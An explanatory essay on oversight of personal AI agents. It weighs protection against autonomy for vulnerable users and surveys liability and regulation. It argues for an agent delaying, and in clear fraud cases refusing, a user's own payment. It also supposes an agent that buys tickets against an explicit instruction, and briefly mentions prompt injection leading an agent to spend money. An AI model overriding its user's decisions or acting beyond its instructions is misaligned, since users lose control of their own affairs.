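The best argument for protection is that it can serve the user's own aims. Ana's grandmother wants to rent an apartment, and sending money to a man who doesn't own it won't get her one. If the agent delays the payment until she learns this, it helps her get what she wants. Losing her savings would also leave her with far fewer choices for the rest of her life. Agents make the problem worse by removing obstacles that used to protect people, such as a trip to the bank and a cashier who asked what the money was for. A waiting period would restore a little of that protection.

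The argument for autonomy begins with adults' freedom to make bad decisions. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, an unwise decision isn't enough to treat someone as unable to decide. Capacity is also specific to each decision, so a man who can't keep track of his invoices may still be capable of deciding to give $1,000 to a nephew his children dislike.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, including the right to control their own financial affairs, and requires governments to provide the support they need to use that capacity. The UN committee that monitors the convention concludes that support should replace systems in which someone else decides in a disabled person's best interests. Some governments disagree, including Australia and Canada, which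 declared when they joined the convention that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances. The Mental Capacity Act still permits such decisions for people who lack capacity.

This argument rests largely on equality. Healthy people are free to make bad investments without asking a relative first, and many lose money that way. An agent that required a second approver for everyone with a diagnosis would deny them a freedom that equally reckless people without a diagnosis keep. The high rate of false alarms also strengthens the argument.

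The two arguments conflict more when a choice merely looks foolish than when it results from a lie or a threat. Ana's grandmother would keep her money if she knew that the man was a swindler. But if she knew that he was poor, charming and unlikely to repay her, she might still want to help him, and Ana's disapproval would be no reason to stop her. The man with mania is the hardest case, because he understands that the letters are permanent and sends them anyway. The best reason to stop him is a limit he set while well. Without one, a short delay is easier to justify than a veto.

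This suggests a rough division of powers:

| Who intervenes | Ground | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| The user's earlier self | A limit set while well | Block or delay the actions it names |
| A parent | The user is a child | Restrict actions, less so as the child grows up |
| A trusted contact | The user chose them | Receive a brief alert and talk to the user |
| A second approver | The user agreed to it | Approve or refuse the few actions the user chose |
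| A guardian or attorney | A court order or a power of attorney in force | Decide within the limits of that authority |
| The company or bank | Specific evidence of fraud or serious harm | Delay the action, or refuse to carry it out |

A worried relative with no such authority can still call the user or report a suspected fraud to the company. The company should investigate the report and keep the user in control of the account while it does.

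### When the second decision-maker is the danger

Every power in that table could also help someone who wants to control the user. A violent partner could insist on being the user's trusted contact and learn from an alert that she was trying to pay a deposit on a flat of her own. A son who expected to inherit could tell the company that his mother was confused and have her payments held. A carer who was allowed to approve invoices could approve the ones he had submitted himself.

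To protect against this, Article 12 requires that measures affecting a person's legal capacity respect the person's wishes and be free of conflicts of interest. They must also be proportionate, last as short a time as possible and face regular review by an independent body. For a personal agent, proportionality means giving the second decision-maker narrow powers. The agent could alert the user's contact that a large payment is on hold without naming the recipient, and a second approver could refuse an invoice without being able to read email, change settings or redirect the money.

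The user should also know who has access. OpenAI tells users before it alerts a trusted contact, and teenagers can see which settings their parents have changed. But notifying the wrong person can cause harm. OpenAI tells a parent when a teenager unlinks their account, which makes sense if the teenager is in danger and the parent is kind, but could lead to punishment if the danger comes from the parent. Each teenager can link to only one parent at a time, so after a bitter divorce, only the parent who links first can use the controls.

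Expiry keeps an arrangement from lasting longer than it is needed. OpenAI ends parental controls when it identifies the user as 18 or older, and notifies both the parent and the user. For an adult, a second approver's power could expire after a year unless the user renewed it in a private session. A controlling partner might still force the user to renew it, but the user would at least have a regular chance to refuse.

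An appeal must go to someone outside the relationship between the user and her trusted contact. Ana's grandmother should be able to reach a trained person at the company who can release a payment or replace her contact. FINRA's rule lets a firm avoid notifying a trusted contact it suspects of exploitation. An agent could follow the same principle by having the user name two contacts and alerting one whenever a payment would benefit the other.

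None of this reliably helps the woman whose partner is standing beside her. The best protection for her may be a delay that applies to everyone. If every first payment above $1,000 waits for two days, the delay gives her partner no reason to think that she has asked for help or that the agent suspects him. During those two days, she might reach a phone alone and quietly cancel the payment.

### A $20,000 loan to someone she has never met

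Suppose the man who says he owns the apartment now tells Ana's grandmother that his bank has frozen his account, and she asks her agent to lend him $20,000. She and the man have written to each other every day for four months but have never met. When she set up the agent last year, she chose Ana as her contact for first payments above $1,000.

The agent should first look for facts. It searches for the photographs he sent and finds the same apartment on a rental agency's site under another owner's name. The match could be an innocent coincidence, but it is much more useful to her than another general warning about new recipients, which he has probably told her to expect. The agent shows her both listings and asks whether anyone has told her what to say if it questions the payment.

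She replies that he used to rent through an agency and that the payment is urgent. The agent now has to decide whether to hold it. Let s be the share of similar payments that are frauds, r the chance that a delay prevents the loss, L the amount, and w the cost of delaying a genuine payment. A delay is worthwhile when

s × r × L > (1 − s) × w

If a delay prevents one fraud in ten and costs a genuine sender $20 in inconvenience, the smallest share of frauds that justifies it is:

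| Payment | Smallest share of frauds that justifies a delay |
|---|---|
| $200 | 50% |
| $2,000 | about 9% |
| $20,000 | about 1% |

These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured r for personal agents. But a large sum can justify a delay even if 99 in 100 such payments are genuine, while a small one can't. A delay is harder to justify when the payment is urgent. If waiting would cost a genuine sender $500, perhaps because a hospital needed the money, delaying the $20,000 payment would be worthwhile only if at least 20% of such payments were frauds.

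A loan to an online friend who refuses to meet has far more than a 1% chance of being a fraud, so the agent holds the payment until Wednesday morning. It tells her why, when the delay will end, how to cancel the payment, and how to reach a person at the company if she thinks the delay is a mistake. It also tells her that it is alerting Ana, as she had asked.

Ana learns that her grandmother has a large first payment on hold and might welcome a call. She doesn't see the love letters. She can phone, look at the two listings with her grandmother and suggest that they call the rental agency together. She can't cancel the payment or extend the delay, because her grandmother agreed only to an alert.

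If the agency confirms that the man has never owned the apartment, Ana's grandmother may well cancel the payment. If she still wants to send it, the agent should refuse, explain the evidence and offer her an appeal. She could then go to her bank, which might delay the payment for its own reasons. The agency might instead say that he is a former client, and the agent might find no other sign of fraud. In that case, if she still wants to lend him the money on Wednesday, the agent should send it, even though Ana is fairly sure that he will never pay it back.

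## Legal duties and liability for what an assistant does

If the man never repays the $20,000, Ana's grandmother will probably bear the loss, at least in the United States, because she told her agent to send the money. The law determines who pays when oversight fails, and it can require companies to build oversight into their products. Lawmakers wrote little of it with personal agents in mind. The most detailed legal text on human oversight, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, doesn't cover most personal agents, and the main American rules on electronic contracts and payments are more than 25 years old.

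### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, has to make several things possible for the people who supervise it:

| What supervisors must be able to do | What this would mean for Ana |
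|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | She can see what the agent is doing and knows which tasks it often gets wrong |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | The app reminds her that fifty good bookings don't guarantee the next one |
| Interpret the output correctly | An approval request shows the facts behind the agent's choice |
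| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can refuse a draft or cancel a room |
| Stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The stop button doesn't leave her with flights to Lisbon and none home |

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Countries can drop this requirement for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

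The clause on automation bias calls for awareness but sets no standard for how many errors people must catch. If users knew about the bias and still missed 86% of dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, a provider might argue that it had met this clause. A regulator could reply that nobody was overseeing the system "effectively". *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act puts the duty mainly on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, people who know about automation bias may still approve a request they should have rejected if they are in a hurry.

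Article 14 doesn't cover most personal agents because the Act classifies systems by their intended use, not by how much a user could lose. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. Planning holidays and answering email aren't on the Act's list, even if the agent can spend a family's savings. An agent could still be high-risk if its provider intended it for one of the listed uses. The law firm Arthur Cox says the Commission's draft guidelines extend to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A company that sold an agent for screening job applicants therefore couldn't avoid the rules by dividing the work into searches, emails and rankings.

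The Act also covers AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. But the 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, automation or convenience, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. An employer that uses a high-risk system must assign trained people to supervise it, but the Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, as Ana does when she plans a holiday.

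Even the systems that Article 14 covers don't have to comply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply to the listed uses on 2 August 2026. After the amendments, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2026. They generally require providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, so an agent may have to identify itself when it writes to an apartment owner in Ana's name.

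### The ban on exploiting vulnerable people

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems of any risk class that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company can break the rule unintentionally, because the distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect.

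*Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the examples of a toy that encourages children to try dangerous challenges and a system that targets older people with scams. A swindler who used AI to find and deceive people like Ana's grandmother would break the rule. The grandmother's own agent probably wouldn't if it only made the payment she asked for. It might if it learned that an older user with memory problems agreed to more purchases late at night, and then saved its offers for that time.

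The threshold of significant harm excludes many ordinary sales tricks. Persuading someone to buy a $12 insurance policy is unlikely to meet it, but draining their savings could. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat significant harm as a separate condition, judged by how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is and whether small effects add up. Many small purchases could therefore count together.

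The ban doesn't clearly cover everyone described earlier. A long-term illness such as dementia fits the word "disability" fairly well, but a first manic episode or a few weeks of grief may not. Coercion by a partner isn't on the list. Because the article only forbids exploitation, it doesn't require an agent to notice that its user is paying the same roofer twice.

### Who pays for the wrong ticket

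Suppose Ana lives in the United States and her agent buys four non-refundable tickets to Lisbon for $2,300, for the week after the school holiday. If she notices the same day, she may be able to cancel without proving anything. For flights booked directly with an airline at least a week ahead, federal rules require the airline either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to let customers cancel within 24 hours without a penalty. Some airlines offer only one of these options.

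Suppose instead that she notices three days later. She could try the airline, her bank or the company behind the agent, and her chances depend on how the agent came to buy the tickets:

| How the agent bought the tickets | Must she honour the contract with the airline? | Can she dispute the payment as unauthorised? | Can she claim against the agent's provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approved the purchase | Yes | Almost certainly not | Only if the request misled her or the agent bought something else |
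| A standing rule allowed it | Very probably | Probably not | Perhaps, if her request gave the right dates |
| She had told it not to buy yet | Probably, but unsettled | Unsettled, and the current wording is against her | This is her strongest claim, but the terms may limit it |

These are likely outcomes under general rules, as courts have decided very little about personal agents.

The airline's position is strong in all three cases. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person's review. Two such programs can make a binding contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds the condition that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds. The model law's official comments treat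 the program as its user's tool, so its actions normally count as the user's.

If Ana told the agent not to buy anything, she can argue that the purchase wasn't her act. The airline will reply that it received a valid order with her name and a working card, and that it couldn't have known about an instruction in a private chat. Courts would probably accept this argument, though they might not if an attacker had taken control of the agent. The model law lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct the error. This probably wouldn't help Ana, because her own agent made the mistake and most airline sites show the dates before payment.

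If the money came from her bank account, Regulation E applies. It limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers, often to $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days. An unauthorised transfer is one that another person starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. Ana's grandmother would have trouble recovering her $20,000 because she ordered the payment herself.

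If the agent ignored an instruction, Ana may still be liable because of an exception for anyone to whom the consumer has given a card or other means of access. According to the official commentary, if that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable until she tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. Regulators wrote this for cases such as a relative who borrows a card. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so a court would first have to decide who started the agent's payment. Ana would probably lose either way, because she either authorised the payment herself or gave access to the company running the agent. After one bad purchase, she should therefore tell her bank, as well as the agent, that the agent's payments are no longer authorised.

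Ana has a better case if the theft happens through prompt injection. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if a thief got the means of access through fraud or robbery. But the attacker may have misled the agent that held Ana's card number without ever seeing the number, and it isn't clear whether the rule covers that. Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which caps losses from unauthorised use at $50. The cap doesn't apply if whoever used the card appeared to the seller to have her permission, as an agent with her card normally would.

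Ana's best claim is therefore against the provider, especially if the record shows both her instruction and the purchase that broke it. But the provider's terms may limit what she can recover. OpenAI's terms of use, effective December 2024, capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. After a year on a $20 monthly plan, the cap would be $240, about a tenth of the price of the tickets. The terms also required arbitration for most disputes in the United States. State consumer law may override parts of such terms, and the outcome of a dispute would depend on which version Ana had accepted.

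A purchase guarantee can be more useful than a legal claim because the buyer may not have to prove who was at fault. However, the return guarantee on Muse's eligible purchases through Link works better for goods such as shoes than for plane tickets.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. Member countries must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products that come onto the market after that date. It covers injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of personal data, but not purely financial loss. A person could therefore have a claim if an agent erased their family photographs, but not if it bought the wrong plane tickets.

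### Official guidance on agents

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority enforces consumer law. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) treats a business as responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in a case where Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

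The CMA recommends a human in the loop, meaning someone with suitable experience who checks the agent's work for the business. It doesn't suggest that a customer's approval can replace this check.

Most of the guidance concerns agents that businesses use to deal with customers, such as those that process refunds. The CMA's companion paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), describes an imaginary agent closer to Muse and Dots, which manages a person's shopping, subscriptions and finances. Its suggested safeguards include mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions, disclosure of the provider's incentives, good records, and clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. The CMA presents these as illustrations, so they don't settle who would pay for Ana's tickets. But it does say that an agent that misleads or pressures consumers in a way that harms their economic interests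 is likely to be unlawful. That would include an agent that secretly favoured sellers who paid its maker.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives organisations more detailed advice on how approval should work. Version 1.0 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends human approval before high-stakes actions or irreversible ones, such as payments, permanent deletions and sent messages. It also suggests approval when the agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal, and lets users add their own limits. It recommends keeping approval requests short and clear. Because people suffer from alert fatigue and automation bias, it also advises organisations to train them, regularly audit how well their oversight works, and add automated monitoring.

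The training and audits fit a workplace, where a company can check whether its staff approve bad invoices. Nobody audits the approvals Ana gives on the bus. IMDA says that people who use agents are also accountable, and it pairs this with a duty to tell them what the agent can do, what data it can reach, what they are responsible for, and whom to contact if it malfunctions.

### Companion chatbots and the suits against OpenAI

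American states have moved faster on chatbots that people treat as companions. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a companion system to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The system must also remind users at least every three hours of a continuing conversation that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal thoughts. If the company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must suggest a break every three hours, and the company must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by violations of the California law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

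Whether these laws apply to personal agents depends on how people use the agents and how companies present them. California exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and New York exempts systems designed and marketed mainly to improve efficiency. An agent that books trips might qualify for both exemptions. But some older Americans use Muse for company as well as errands, and an agent that remembers its user and keeps up a relationship starts to resemble the bots California's law describes. The duties in both laws concern conversations, so a chatbot could remind a teenager to take a break and then help an agent spend his parents' money without violating either law.

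Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to the article, the eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that its age-specific protections lead the industry and that it wants to work with states on policies for all AI companies.

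These allegations are about a chatbot, but the same legal theory could apply to an agent. If a company advertises that its agent asks before every purchase and the agent often doesn't, an attorney general could call the advertising deceptive without deciding who was at fault for any particular purchase.

### Whether approval shifts the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a human operator can take the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An approval request could put Ana in this position. The company chooses the model, writes the request and decides what to leave out. Ana has a few seconds to choose between two buttons, and if she approves, the record shows that she agreed. People miss most dangerous actions under these conditions, so the company could gain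 a legal defence from a check it knows is weak.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* reports a more radical proposal from Ben Green, who studies government algorithms. He would replace human oversight with institutional oversight, in which an institution has to justify and evaluate a system before using it, subject to democratic review. For personal agents, this might mean that a company would have to show a regulator how often its agent bought the wrong thing, and how often users noticed, before it could rely on users' approval.

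The counterargument is that people should be responsible for what they delegate. Ana chose to use an agent, she benefits from it, and she knows best which week the school is closed. Someone who sends a relative to buy tickets can't return them just because the relative misheard. If users could disown their agents' purchases, some would blame the agent whenever they changed their minds, and sellers would block agents or raise prices in response.

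This reply works well for the airline, which had no part in the mistake and couldn't have prevented it, but is much weaker for the provider, which could have prevented it and can learn from thousands of similar mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 1% of $2,300 purchases wrong and users catch 13.6% of the errors when asked. The remaining errors cost an average of about $20 per purchase. If users bear that cost, most pay nothing and a few lose $2,300. A provider that bears it can spread it over all its customers and has a financial reason to make fewer mistakes.

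Holding providers liable for every loss would also have drawbacks. They might refuse useful tasks, and users would have less reason to read what they approve. The effect on approval requests depends on how courts treat a user's click. If any click protects the provider from liability, it will want to ask about everything, including museum tickets, and approval fatigue will get worse. If a click never protects the provider, it has less reason to ask, even when the user could easily have spotted the problem.

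Under a fairer rule, users who approve a request would be responsible only for what it clearly showed them. If the request clearly showed the travel dates and Ana approved the wrong week, she should bear at least part of the loss. If it read only "Buy tickets to Lisbon?", the provider should bear it. If she had given the agent a standing rule, she would be responsible for purchases that a reasonable person would expect that rule to allow. If the agent ignored a direct instruction, the provider would pay. No legislature has adopted this approach for personal agents, but regulators have applied a similar idea to app stores. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Apple hadn't told parents that entering their password for one purchase allowed children to make more for the next 15 minutes. Apple settled and agreed to refund at least $32.5 million.

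The rule still doesn't protect a user who reads a clear request and approves it because someone has deceived her. Britain has separate rules for bank transfers. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of fraud who authorised a domestic transfer themselves, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. A firm can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless a vulnerability made them less able to protect themselves from the fraud. Under those rules, Ana's grandmother could approve a transfer to the swindler and still get her money back. The company behind her agent would owe her nothing under the scheme, because it covers only payment firms.
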